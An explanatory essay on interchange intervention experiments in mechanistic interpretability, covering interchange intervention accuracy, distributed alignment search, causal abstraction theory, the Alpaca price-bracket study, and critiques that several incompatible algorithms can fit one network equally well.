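# Choosing counterfactual inputs and high-level models in interchange experiments

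## What an interchange experiment tests and what the analyst chooses

An interchange experiment tests a claim about how a neural network computes its output. The experimenter runs the network on two inputs, copies part of its internal state from one run into the other, lets the altered run finish, and checks whether the output changes as a proposed algorithm predicts. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research that tries to describe the workings of trained networks as algorithms a person can follow. Many researchers call it activation patching, though that name also covers cruder operations such as zeroing part of the state or adding noise to it, as Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods.

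A researcher can print every weight and every intermediate number in a trained network. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) note in *Causal Abstraction* that these vectors and weight matrices already form a complete causal account of the network, but one that gives a human reader almost no understanding. People want a shorter account, with variables such as "these two objects are the same" or "carry the one". Many short accounts will match the network's answers, and the interchange experiment is a standard way of checking whether one of them also matches its intermediate computation.

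### Decoding a variable and using it

The obvious first step is to look for the variable in the network's hidden states, the vectors of numbers that its intermediate layers produce. A researcher collects hidden states for many inputs and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the variable from them. If the probe predicts the variable accurately, the hidden states contain information about it.

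A network may not use information that a probe can decode from its hidden state. For example, a network that computes whether two numbers are equal might have one hidden coordinate that records whether the first number is even, but only zero weights leading out of that coordinate. A probe would decode evenness perfectly, yet changing the coordinate would never change the output.

A second weakness of probes is that they compute things themselves. If the hidden state contains plain copies of *a* and *b*, a strong enough probe can work out whether *a* equals *b* even if the network never does. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, review the long debate over how powerful a probe should be. They describe proposals to control for memorisation and to trade a probe's accuracy against its complexity, but in their reading the field never settled the question.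 Probes may also miss things. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, found variables spread across many neurons, and suggest that direct probing may fail to reveal the causal role of such a representation.

Swapping part of the hidden state between two runs directly tests whether the network uses a variable, because the analyst changes the state and then observes the output. If that part carries the variable and later layers read it from there, overwriting it with its value from a run where the variable was different should change the output just as changing the variable would. Mueller and colleagues give the usual reason for taking the new value from another run rather than inventing one, which is that the component then only takes values it would actually reach. A network forced into an arbitrary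 state may behave abnormally for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis.

### One swap, worked through

The standard example is the hierarchical equality task, which psychologists have long used to test relational reasoning. The input is four objects, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and the correct answer is the truth value of (a==b)==(c==d). This is true exactly when both pairs match or neither does.

A natural algorithm for this computes the left equality, a==b, and the right equality, c==d, then compares the two results. The *high-level model* is this candidate algorithm written as a causal graph with named intermediate variables. The experimenter must then say where in the network each variable is stored. A *site* is a layer, token position, set of neurons, or subspace of the hidden state where a swap can happen. An *alignment* is the claim that a given site holds a given high-level variable, for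 instance that four particular neurons in the first layer hold the left equality.

The experimenter modifies the run on a *base* input by copying in a value from the run on a *source* input, which many papers, including *MIB*, call the counterfactual input.

| | Left equality | Right equality | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base (1,1,0,5) | true | false | false |
| Source (1,2,4,4) | false | true | false |
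| Base, with the left equality taken from the source | false | false | true |

The last row comes from the high-level model alone. Its prediction, true, is the *counterfactual label* for this pair. The experimenter then performs the corresponding intervention on the network. They run it on (1,2,4,4) and record the contents of the site, then run it on (1,1,0,5), overwrite the site with the recorded contents, and let the later layers run as usual. If the network outputs true, the pair counts as a hit.

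This pair is a fairly demanding test because the network outputs "false" on both inputs when it runs undisturbed. If the site had no influence on the output, the answer would stay "false", as in the base run. If the site were so large that it included the whole hidden layer, the altered run would become the source run and the answer would again be "false", so both mistakes would count as misses.

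The same operation works on language models. Mueller and colleagues give an example from two-digit addition, hypothesizing that the model carries the one as people do on paper. The base is 17+25 and the source is 30+47. Adding 7 and 5 produces a carry but adding 0 and 7 doesn't, so replacing the base's carry with the source's should change the answer from 42 to 32. The site is a pair of features in the model's hidden vector at the second number. If the model answers 32 after the replacement, the result counts in favor of the hypothesis.

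### The score

A single hit proves little, so experimenters repeat the swap over many pairs and report the share of hits. This is *interchange intervention accuracy*, or IIA:

$$\mathrm{IIA}=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(b,s)\in P}\mathbf{1}\big[\,N_{Z\leftarrow Z(s)}(b)=H_{X\leftarrow X(s)}(b)\,\big]$$

Here *P* is the set of base-source pairs, *N* the network, *H* the high-level model, *X* one of its variables, and *Z* the site that supposedly holds *X*. The left side of the equation in brackets is the network's output on base *b* when site *Z* is set to the value it takes on source *s*. The right side is the counterfactual label. The bracket equals 1 when the two sides agree and 0 otherwise.

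The experimenter chooses the set *P* in this formula. The version in the 2023 alignment paper averages over every combination of inputs, but Geiger and colleagues, in *Causal Abstraction*, average over a probability distribution of interventions, which someone has to choose. They also note that if the base and source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy on the task.

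The score depends on the high-level model only through its output after the swap. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) emphasizes that the model's variables, mechanisms and causal graph play no further part. Two quite different algorithms whose labels match on every pair in *P* will therefore get the same IIA at the same site.

Papers also define success differently. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) counts a pair as a success only if the swap gives the right answer for every variable in the high-level model. A pair that works for the left equality but fails for the right one is therefore a failure, whereas scoring the variables separately would give one success out of two. Guessing also usually scores above zero. When a task has two answers and the experimenter balances the data between them, as Geiger, Wu and their co-authors did for hierarchical equality, a network that ignores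 the swap and guesses will score about 0.5.

### Learning where the variable is

So far the experimenter has picked the site by hand. Earlier work mostly treated sites as sets of whole neurons and searched through the sets one by one. This search is slow and can also give the wrong answer. Geiger and colleagues show how it can go wrong, using a network small enough to check on paper.

The network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and must answer true only if both are 1. It has two hidden neurons:

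$$h_1 = 0.94\,x_1 - 0.34\,x_2,\qquad h_2 = 0.34\,x_1 + 0.94\,x_2$$

The network outputs true when its two neurons sum to more than 1.8, which is correct for all four possible inputs. To test the hypothesis that the first neuron holds the first input, we can use (0,1) as the base and (1,1) as the source. Swapping in the source's first input gives the high-level model two true inputs, so it predicts true. In the network, we replace the base's first neuron value with the source's, which is 0.60, and keep the base's second, which is 0.94. The sum is 1.54, so the network outputs false and the hypothesis fails.

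But the two hidden neurons are the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees. Rotating the hidden state back by the same angle recovers the inputs as its coordinates. If we swap the first coordinate there and rotate the result forward again, the neurons sum to 1.88, so the network answers true. The network was using the variable all along, but it encoded the variable in a direction that didn't line up with any single neuron.

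Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such directions automatically. An *alignment map* is an invertible function that re-expresses a hidden state so that a variable has its own coordinates. DAS uses gradient descent to find a map that is a rotation (strictly, an orthogonal matrix). The experimenter fixes a layer and a number of coordinates *k*, uses the high-level model to compute the counterfactual label for each training pair, and then repeats the following steps.

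1. Run the network on the base and on the source up to the chosen layer, which gives two hidden states, $h_b$ and $h_s$.
2. Multiply both by the same matrix *R*.
3. In the rotated base state, replace *k* coordinates with the corresponding ones from the rotated source state, and leave the rest alone.
4. Multiply by the inverse of *R* to return to the network's own coordinates.
5. Put the result back into the base run and let the remaining layers compute an output.
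6. Measure how far that output is from the counterfactual label, and adjust *R* to reduce the gap.

Steps 2 to 4 fit on one line. If *P*ₖ keeps the *k* chosen coordinates and sets the others to zero, the new hidden state is

$$h' = R^{-1}\big[(I-P_k)\,R\,h_b + P_k\,R\,h_s\big]$$

Only *R* changes, while the network's weights and the high-level model stay fixed throughout. For an algorithm with two intermediate variables, the experimenter reserves two separate blocks of coordinates. Each swap fills one or both blocks, using a separate source input for each block.

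DAS did much better than a brute-force search over groups of neurons on hierarchical equality. Geiger and colleagues trained a three-layer network until it solved the task perfectly, then looked for both equalities at once. In the first layer of a network with 16 neurons per layer, DAS reached an IIA of 0.88 with one coordinate per variable and 1.00 with eight, while the best brute-force result was 0.60. The DAS figures are the best of three runs and were measured on the training pairs, which probably didn't inflate them much because a 16-by-16 rotation has little room to memorise 640,000 pairs.

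### What a perfect match would require

IIA is a percentage used as a proxy for *constructive abstraction*, a relation that either holds or doesn't. Constructive abstraction requires that each high-level variable have its own group of low-level variables, with no overlap between groups, and that the values in each group translate to a value of its variable. For every intervention, changing the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating first and then making the corresponding change in the algorithm. When a rotation or other alignment map is applied first, the groups consist of the new coordinates instead of neurons.

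Requiring agreement under every intervention is demanding, because a neuron can hold any real number and most combinations of numbers never occur in any run. In practice, researchers check a weaker condition, which Sutter and colleagues call *input-restricted* abstraction. The network and the algorithm must agree only for internal values that some actual input produces, either directly or through further swaps of the same kind. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) describes much the same idea as "interchange abstraction", because the states arising from the network itself may be the only ones anyone can check.

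The two-neuron network shows the gap between the strong form and the weak one. After the rotation back, its first coordinate is always 0 or 1, and for those values it behaves exactly as the algorithm requires. But if we set that coordinate to 1.5 by hand and leave the second at 0, the neurons sum to 1.92 and the network outputs true. The algorithm would output false whether we translated 1.5 as true or false, because the second input is false. No interchange experiment will reveal this mismatch, because no input produces 1.5. *Causal Abstraction* handles such values by leaving their translation undefined.

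Even the weaker relation is hard to verify fully outside toy cases. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues build a network by hand to solve hierarchical equality over three shapes. It has 81 possible inputs, so a computer can check all 81² combinations of base and source for swaps of one variable and all 81³ for swaps of both. Experimenters can't check every combination for a language model whose inputs are sentences, so they sample. *PLOT* (2026) therefore treats a high IIA as support for the proposed correspondence on the tested pairs, but not as enough by itself to establish an exact or constructive abstraction.

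### What the analyst chooses

Before any percentage comes out, then, somebody has made a series of decisions, and each of them can move the number.

- The task inputs. Mueller and colleagues discard every example where the model answers the base or any of its source inputs wrongly, so their scores describe the model only where it succeeds, and a hypothesis that breaks down on the hard cases can still look good.
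- The base-source pairs. Mueller and colleagues warn that naive sampling can leave out crucial settings, and if the missing pairs are those on which two algorithms disagree, both algorithms get the same score.
- The high-level model. All three of the algorithms that Geiger, Wu and their co-authors tried on hierarchical equality solve the task perfectly, yet in the same first layer, with eight coordinates per variable, the one with both equalities scored 1.00, one with only the left equality 0.90, and one that merely stores the first object 0.52.
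- The site. The perfect score for both equalities in the first layer fell to 0.57 in the second and 0.50 in the third, and for the carry in Llama-3.1 8B, an open language model, DAS in *MIB* gets 54% averaged over layers and 65% if one reports the best layer.
- The class of alignment maps. When Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation with a more flexible non-linear map, the decline in the later layers vanished, which may mean that the map found variables a rotation can't reach, or that a flexible enough map can produce agreement with a false hypothesis.

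## The case for reading agreement under intervention as evidence

Each of these choices can change the score, but the researchers who developed the method still regard a high score as good evidence. They are a group around Atticus Geiger, Zhengxuan Wu, Thomas Icard, Christopher Potts and Noah Goodman, most of them at Stanford University when they wrote the main papers. They argue that a high-level model makes many precise predictions about swaps, and that a wrong model should get a good share of them wrong.

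### Predictions that a wrong algorithm should miss

Every correct algorithm for hierarchical equality gives the same output for each input, so ordinary testing can't distinguish between them. Their predictions can differ under swaps, and there are far more possible swaps than inputs. The three-shape version has 81 inputs, but the algorithm with both equalities makes 6,561 predictions for swaps of the left equality, another 6,561 for swaps of the right, and 531,441 for swaps of both.

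Suppose a network computes the left equality and stores it at the site, but an analyst claims that the site contains the first object. The pair from the worked example, with base (1,1,0,5) and source (1,2,4,4), shows that the claim is wrong. Both inputs start with 1, so copying the first object would change nothing, and the analyst's model predicts false. But the intervention copies "not equal" from the source, so the network outputs true.

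The two models disagree when the source's first object matches the second object of either the source or the base, but not both. With three equally likely shapes, the probability of this is 2 × ⅓ × ⅔, or 4/9. The wrong hypothesis would therefore get 2,916 of the 6,561 swaps wrong and score 0.56 at that site, even though its algorithm solves the task perfectly.

A score near 1 would then be a strange coincidence if the algorithm were wrong. In the 2025 *Journal of Machine Learning Research* version of *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues add that neural networks suit this kind of test unusually well, because an experimenter can read and overwrite any number in a network exactly. Nobody can set every variable in the weather, a brain or an economy. Geiger and colleagues conclude that claims about a network's structure can meet "the highest standard of rigorous falsification through experimentation".

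In the coincidence argument, though, a match supports a hypothesis only to the extent that rival hypotheses predicted a different output. The argument is also strongest when the analyst chooses the site before looking at any swaps, because a search guided by the counterfactual labels will produce some agreement by itself. Comparing several algorithms under the same search partly addresses this problem, and the developers have done so since their first experiments with learned alignments.

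### Which interventions count

To compare a network with an algorithm, the analyst has to translate the network's hidden values into values of the algorithm's variables. Geiger and colleagues do this by running the same input through both, then mapping the hidden values it produces at the site to the value the algorithm's variable takes.

A hypothesis can also fail because no consistent rule of this kind exists. Suppose the site holds only the first object, and the analyst claims it holds the left equality. The inputs (1,1,0,5) and (1,2,0,5) leave identical contents in the site, but the left equality is true for the first input and false for the second. No rule can therefore translate the site's contents into the value of the left equality, so the abstraction fails for that site.

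The rule also limits which interventions count, because only contents that some input produces have a translation. Geiger and colleagues defend this limit by comparing swaps with *activation steering*, in which an experimenter pushes a hidden state in a fixed direction to change a network's behavior. Steering can produce hidden states that no input produces. It can even work through a component that has the same value on every input, where a swap between two runs would change nothing. So in their view, a successful interchange analysis gives the experimenter control over the network, but successful steering doesn't show how the network reasons.

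Ablation experiments, which remove or scramble part of the hidden state, can show that a network uses a concept but not how. LIME, which fits a simple model to a network's answers near one input, gives the same explanation for any two networks with the same behavior. An interchange experiment is a stricter test than either, because the algorithm has to predict which answer follows from each particular replacement. I think this comparison is the most persuasive part of the theoretical case, although it supports using swaps over other methods but doesn't show that a given set of swaps is enough.

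### Partial agreement

Trained networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so the developers want a graded notion of faithfulness. Geiger and colleagues define one with three ingredients: a measure of similarity between two states of the algorithm, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic that summarizes the results. In symbols, the score is

$$\mathbb{S}_{I\sim\mathbb{P}}\Big[\mathrm{Sim}\big(\tau(N_I),\,H_{\omega(I)}\big)\Big]$$

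Here *N* with subscript *I* is the state of the network after intervention *I*, and τ translates that state into the algorithm's variables. The function ω maps *I* to the matching intervention on the algorithm *H*. IIA is the special case where Sim is 1 if the outputs agree and 0 otherwise, and the statistic is the average. An analyst may choose a cutoff η and call the algorithm an η-approximate abstraction when the score exceeds it.

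In their example, one model adds two whole numbers exactly, and a simpler one handles only multiples of ten. To compare them, we round the exact model's inputs and sum down to the nearest ten. For 17 + 25, the exact sum is 42, which rounds to 40, but the simpler model adds 10 and 20 and gets 30, so the error is 10. The error is 10 for the 45 of 100 possible pairs of last digits that add up to at least 10, and 0 for the rest, so the average error is 4.5.

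The same two models would score quite differently with another metric or other test inputs. They agree exactly 55% of the time, and their worst error is 10. Geiger and colleagues note that Sander Beckers and co-authors proposed a worst-case measure in 2019. If we tested only numbers ending in 0 to 4, the simpler model would look perfect because there would never be a carry.

Geiger and colleagues accept this dependence and argue that the right measure varies with the use. Someone might need a perfectly faithful account of a network on inputs where safety is at stake, but tolerate a rough one elsewhere. That seems reasonable, but it means that an IIA of 0.9 can't be interpreted without knowing the distribution it was measured on. It could reflect occasional misses across all inputs or total failure on a tenth of them.

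Graded scores also let the analyst rank candidate algorithms. In their 2023 alignment paper, Geiger and colleagues say that even when no algorithm reaches 100%, one with a higher score is a better approximation of the network.

### The first experiments with learned alignments

The 2023 paper applied this ranking to two tasks, with three candidate algorithms for each. On hierarchical equality, the experimenters tested the 16-neuron network and a wider one with 32 neurons per layer. In the wider network's first layer, with sixteen coordinates per variable, the candidates using both equalities and the left equality alone each scored 0.99, while the one using the first object scored 0.49, about chance.

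In their "brute-force search" over whole neurons, Geiger and colleagues tried only windows of neighboring neurons, because there are far too many possible groups to check. They also converted the learned rotation to the closest assignment of whole neurons, which raised the best score for both equalities from 0.60 to 0.73. DAS beat both methods by a wide margin, but some untested group of scattered neurons might have done better.

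A high score for the left equality could still be misleading, because the site might store the two objects and leave the comparison to later layers. Copying both objects would copy their equality too, so every swap would produce the predicted output. To test for this, the experimenters froze the learned rotation and trained a second one inside the left-equality subspace to find the identity of the first object. The best score was 0.51. They concluded that the network stored the relation itself, separately from the objects.

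The second task gave the opposite result. The network was BERT, an older language model, which the experimenters had trained further to judge whether one sentence implies another. The two sentences differ by one word. Talking to someone in a taxi implies talking to someone in a car, but adding "not" to both sentences reverses the implication. The natural algorithm has one variable for whether the sentences contain a negation and another for whether the differing word in the first sentence implies its replacement in the second.

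| Candidate for the sentence task | Learned alignment, layer 9 | Closest whole-neuron alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Negation and word implication | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Word implication only | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| Identity of one word | 0.96 | 0.50 |

The learned alignments in the table used 256 coordinates per variable. The experimenters searched the word-implication subspace for word identities and found them with an IIA of 0.98. They concluded that the apparent representation of the implication was a pair of stored words.

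So one of the original demonstrations includes a perfect score of 1.00 for a variable that the network apparently didn't compute at that site. The developers found this themselves with a further interchange experiment, which counts in the method's favor. But the score didn't reveal the problem, and they would have missed it if they hadn't thought to look for the words.

These scores are again the best of three runs on training pairs. That matters more here than for the small network, because a 768-by-768 rotation has about 295,000 free parameters and the experimenters trained it on at most 24,000 pairs. But they also tracked accuracy on unseen pairs during training.

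### Alpaca and the price bracket

Both of those networks had learned a single task. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) studied an existing general-purpose language model, Alpaca, without training it further. Alpaca is a 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA with extra training to follow instructions. The prompt asked it to say yes if an item's price lay between two bounds, and no otherwise. The prices and bounds were random amounts from $0.00 to $9.99, and the bounds were between $2.50 and $7.50 apart because Alpaca made too many mistakes outside that range. It answered 85% of the prompts correctly.

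They compared four algorithms, each of which solves the task perfectly:

- *Left boundary* has one true-or-false variable for whether the price is above the lower bound. The final step checks the upper bound.
- *Left and right boundary* has a variable for each of the two checks, and the final step requires both to be true.
- *Mid-point distance* finds the middle of the bracket and answers yes if the price is no further from it than half the bracket's width. The experiment aligned only the mid-point.
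- *Bracket identity* stores the two bounds together and leaves the comparison for the end.

Each training pair consisted of two sampled prompts, a base and a source. The candidate algorithm was used to compute the expected output for the base when its variable took the value it had in the source. An invented pair shows how the predictions differ. Suppose the base has a price of $1.50 and a bracket from $2.00 to $6.00, and the source has a price of $8.00 and a bracket from $3.00 to $7.00. Both prices fall outside their brackets, so both answers are no.

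| Candidate | Prediction after the swap | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | yes | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Left and right boundary | yes if the left check moves, no if the right check moves | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Mid-point distance | no | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| Bracket identity | no | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

Copying the left check from the source to the base changes the answer because the source price is above the source's lower bound and the base price is below the base's upper bound. Copying the mid-point or the whole bracket leaves the answer unchanged because $1.50 is still outside the bracket.

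Wu and colleagues introduced Boundless DAS, a variant of DAS that learns the number of coordinates along with the rotation. It gives each coordinate a weight between 0 and 1 and gradually forces each weight to 0 or 1 during training. In successful runs, each variable needed only 5–10% of the hidden state. They tested seven of Alpaca's 32 layers, at every token from the first digit of the price to the end of the prompt, and kept the best of three runs. The IIAs in the table are the highest over these sites.

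Wu and colleagues conclude that Alpaca checks the boundaries. The comparison supports this better than a single high score could, because the search was equally flexible for all four candidates. The two boundary models scored 0.36 to 0.40 higher than they did with a random rotation, while the other two scored 0.10 to 0.12 higher. Alpaca's own accuracy of 0.85 is a rough ceiling on the scores, although they can exceed it when a swap happens to correct a wrong answer.

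However, the range of rival models was narrow. The two boundary models don't compete with each other, since a network that checks both boundaries also checks the left one. The test may also have been unfair to the losing models. The prompt gives the bracket before the price, but the search started only at the price. If Alpaca stored the bounds at earlier tokens and retrieved them when needed, both losing models could score badly without being wrong.

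Wu and colleagues also left out at least three obvious alternatives:

- The right boundary alone. The joint model includes this check, but its 0.86 combines swaps of both checks and doesn't show how well the right one does by itself.
- The distance between the price and the mid-point. After reading the price, a network using this algorithm would have more reason to hold the distance than the mid-point.
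- The finished yes-or-no answer, which any network has to compute somewhere before it responds.

The last of these probably doesn't explain the high score for the left boundary. If we draw pairs of prompts at random from the stated ranges, moving the finished answer and moving the left check give the same prediction about 68% of the time. A site that held only the finished answer would therefore score about 0.68 on the left-boundary test, even in a network that never made mistakes. I'd still have liked to see the experiment, since the study may have used a different mix of pairs.

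### Changing the prompt

An alignment might also fit peculiarities of the prompts used to train it. Wu and colleagues tested this by learning an alignment in one setting and reusing it in another without further training.

Training for the left boundary used prompts with a single bracket, $5.49 to $8.49, and testing used $2.51 to $5.51. The best IIA was 0.94 on the old bracket and 0.95 on the new one. This is good evidence that the site doesn't encode a particular price threshold, since the same coordinates worked for a different one.

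For the model with both boundaries, they put irrelevant text in front of the instruction, using 20 passages written by GPT-4. The best IIA fell only from 0.86 to 0.83. It was also 0.83 when they asked for "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No". With the new answer words, the alignment transferred less well in the top layers at the last token, where they think Alpaca combines its result with the words of the answer. In the same checks, a spurious alignment that the method had found in an untrained network dropped to 0%.

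Wu and colleagues also separated the prompts that Alpaca answered correctly from those it didn't. The best IIA was 0.88 on the first group and 0.71 on 1,000 prompts from the second, with a similar pattern of scores across layers and tokens. They suggest that Alpaca uses the same mechanism in both cases and narrowly misses the right answer in the second.

These tests make it hard to dismiss the Alpaca alignment as an accident of wording. They provide less evidence about whether the site represents the left check itself. If it held some other quantity that usually varies with the left check, the alignment could hold just as well under a new prefix or answer format.

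### What the developers say a high score leaves open

Wu and colleagues, who are among the method's developers, write that an IIA of 100% would identify a correct causal structure, "though perhaps not the only correct abstraction".

One reason for this, which Geiger and colleagues show in their 2025 theory paper, is that an analyst can simplify a correct high-level model by dropping variables and connecting the remaining ones directly. If we drop the right equality from the two-equality algorithm, we get the algorithm with only the left equality, and both are true of the same network. Similarly, in their example of a sorting program, one can describe every comparison the program makes or only the list after each pass. These descriptions are compatible, so a perfect score for one is no evidence against the others.

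A score below 100% also falls short of exact abstraction, and even a perfect one doesn't cover hidden values that no input produces.

A low score is also limited as evidence. Wu and colleagues note that their search could miss a variable that the network represents in a highly non-linear way. They also say that they can test only the causal models they think of, and they tried four in the Alpaca study.

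## The case that the test cannot single out one algorithm

Most interchange studies, like the Alpaca one, begin with someone picking one or a few plausible algorithms. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) object in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that nobody has a systematic method for choosing them. When a candidate scores well, the experimenter still doesn't know how many untested algorithms would have scored just as well.

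Méloux and colleagues borrow a term from statistics for this problem, *non-identifiability*. A statistical model is identifiable if different parameter settings always lead to different data, so that enough data will determine the setting. Explanations of a network are non-identifiable when several incompatible ones pass the same test equally well.

Newer work tries to avoid choosing high-level models by hand. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) proves that an existing algorithm can learn a high-level model from the low-level system, provided that many of the low-level variables do similar jobs. The evidence so far comes from simulations with a known answer and from a qualitative assessment of one network that does arithmetic.

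### Trying every explanation on a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues made their networks so small that a computer could try every explanation of a given kind. Their main example is XOR, the logic gate that returns true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The experiment goes like this:

1. Train a small multi-layer perceptron, a plain network in which each layer feeds the next, until it computes the gate.
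2. List the candidate algorithms. These are formulas that build XOR out of simpler gates, and at depth 3 there are 56 of them.
3. Take a candidate and try every subset of neurons as the site for each of its intermediate variables.
4. For each resulting alignment, carry out the swaps on all pairs of inputs and compute the IIA.
5. Keep the alignments with an IIA of exactly 1, and among those only the minimal ones, which contain no smaller alignment that also works.

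They ran this search on their XOR network for only two candidate algorithms. It found 159 perfect minimal alignments, with at least one for each algorithm, so the test did not determine which algorithm the network used or where in the network the variables were.

An appendix covers all 56 formulas, four of which passed. Two of those four are the same formula rewritten with De Morgan's law, which turns "not both" into "at least one is false", and they are aligned with the same neurons, so three would be a fairer count. The 159 is also unusually high. One of the paper's tables gives averages of 2.70 algorithms and 9.86 alignments.

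Widening the layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of perfect alignments from 8 to 3,700, and fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one. Some of this increase comes from the larger number of subsets in a wider layer. The search picks a subset of neurons for every variable, and a layer of two neurons has 3 non-empty subsets while a layer of five has 31. The 3,700 therefore mostly reflects how many places there are to put a variable, which is a different problem from having many algorithms to choose between.

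Training one network on several gates at once reduced the count, up to four gates. This makes sense because a network that computes more functions has less room for redundancy. But Méloux and colleagues report on their poster that the problem persisted in the multi-task setting, and that neither longer training nor added noise removed it. They also found explanations in untrained networks, so a perfect alignment doesn't always reflect a mechanism learned in training.

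A later study of small Boolean networks, *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, also finds that layer width matters. It counts *circuits*, subsets of a network's nodes and connections that reproduce its behavior, and finds significantly more equivalent circuits when layers are wider. Training methods that encourage sparse networks were only weakly linked to uniqueness.

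### Two perfect scores in one network

It may seem odd that two different algorithms can both score 1. An invented network with five hidden neurons shows how it can happen. Each neuron is 1 if the condition in its bracket holds and 0 otherwise:

$$p=[a-b>0.5],\qquad q=[b-a>0.5],\qquad v=[a+b>1.5]$$

$$r=[p+q+v>0.5],\qquad s=[v-p-q>0.5],\qquad \text{output}=[r-s>0.5]$$

| Input (*a*, *b*) | *p*, *q*, *v* | *r*, *s* | Output |
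|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | false |
| (1,0) | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | true |
| (0,1) | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0 | true |
| (1,1) | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1 | false |

Suppose Ann thinks the network checks whether *a* is true and *b* is false, checks whether *b* is true and *a* is false, and answers true if either check succeeds. She aligns her two variables with *p* and *q*. Bob thinks the network checks whether at least one input is true, checks whether both are, and answers true if the first check succeeds and the second fails. He aligns his two variables with *r* and *s*.

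With (1,1) as the base and (1,0) as the source, Ann copies *p* from the source, and her algorithm predicts true. In the network, *p* and *v* are now both 1, which makes *r* 1 and *s* 0, so the output is true. Bob copies *s* from the source, also predicts true, and is also right. Both algorithms are right for every other swap too, because the output is true exactly when *p* or *q* is 1, whatever the value of *v*, and also exactly when *r* is 1 and *s* is 0. Both therefore get an IIA of 1, and no choice of input pairs will lower either score.

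Ann and Bob conflict only if each claims to have found the single algorithm that the network runs. If they claim only that the network has these variables at these sites, both are right, and a longer algorithm that computes *p*, *q* and *v* and then *r* and *s* includes both accounts. The method's developers already accept this kind of compatibility in their sorting example.

So counting the perfect alignments overstates how much they conflict. Some of the 159 may be parts of one longer account, though others may be incompatible. But having so many is still a serious problem for an analyst who tests Ann's algorithm, gets a perfect score, and concludes that the network uses that algorithm.

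### How far the result reaches

Méloux and colleagues computed IIA over all pairs of inputs, so sampling didn't cause this ambiguity. In bigger tasks, a careful choice of pairs can separate rival algorithms, but here there were no untested pairs left to distinguish the surviving ones.

But testing every pair means testing only 16 base-source pairs for each variable, because two binary inputs have only four possible combinations. Bob's variable for whether both inputs are true has the same value in the base and the source in ten of those pairs. The swap changes the variable in the other six, and his algorithm predicts a changed output in only five of them. In the earlier three-shape equality task, an algorithm makes 6,561 predictions for each variable, any of which could be wrong.

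The variables are just as limited, because two binary inputs have only 16 true-or-false functions. A group of neurons that tracks something relevant to XOR will therefore often match a variable in some formula. In a larger task with richer variables, a false hypothesis could fail in many more ways.

However, a larger network also gives candidate algorithms more ways to pass the test, because there are more sites to search, and a learned rotation adds still more. It isn't obvious which effect is stronger in a language model. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that using toy networks limits their conclusions, and an exhaustive search is infeasible in much larger ones.

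Related evidence from language models concerns circuits and neurons rather than high-level algorithms. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for circuits that complete sentences like "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" with the right name. They penalized each new search for reusing connections from circuits they had already found. Two of the resulting circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, shared only 96, or 4.1% of the distinct connections in the two circuits. Each picked the right name 100% of the time when the experimenters set all other connections to zero.

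This result is striking, but checking for right answers is a much weaker test than interchange interventions, and the two circuits might run the same algorithm over different connections. They also don't look like a main mechanism and a backup, because deleting the smaller circuit drops accuracy to about 46% even though it leaves 1,193 of the larger one's 1,289 connections.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) used an intervention closer to an interchange. Three language models with one to two billion parameters answered two-step questions, such as one whose intermediate answer is "Simba" and whose final answer is "Scar". Yavuz picked 12 neurons per question and, for each of their 4,096 subsets, replaced the neurons' values with those from a question whose answer is the intermediate one. Replacing all 12 flipped the model's preference from the final answer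 to the intermediate one in 28 of 32 cases, while replacing random neurons never did.

In 17 of those 28 cases, two subsets that shared no neurons could each flip the preference alone. This was common when the model was unsure of its answer (13 of 15 cases) and less so when it was confident (4 of 13), though Yavuz chose the cut-off after looking at some of the results. The ambiguity about location therefore occurs in pretrained models too, and it varies from question to question. Neither study shows how many algorithms would pass.

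### Four ways to be wrong, and the statistical remedies

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a later and broader critique from the same Grenoble laboratory, takes its title from a 2009 experiment. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "brain activity" that predicted the emotions in the pictures, because they had run thousands of comparisons without correcting for chance. The paper argues that interpretability has similar problems and distinguishes four that need different treatment.

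| Failure | What goes wrong | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result varies with the sample, the random seed or the settings | Confidence intervals and corrections for multiple comparisons |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the allowed kind fits badly | Report the error that the best explanation leaves |
| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | Ask richer questions, restrict the allowed explanations, or report the whole set that fits |
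| Mismatch of measure and claim | The experiment measures something other than what the claim is about | Run the same analysis on randomized networks |

Estimation error is the easiest problem to fix. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) gives confidence intervals for IIA and similar scores, including intervals that stay valid if the experimenter checks the results repeatedly and stops early. With the simplest of these bounds and a sample size fixed in advance, estimating IIA at 95% confidence takes about 740 pairs to get within five percentage points and about 18,400 to get within one. The intervals help when comparing two methods that score 0.86 and 0.90, but not when comparing Ann and Bob, whose scores are both exactly 1 with no sampling error.

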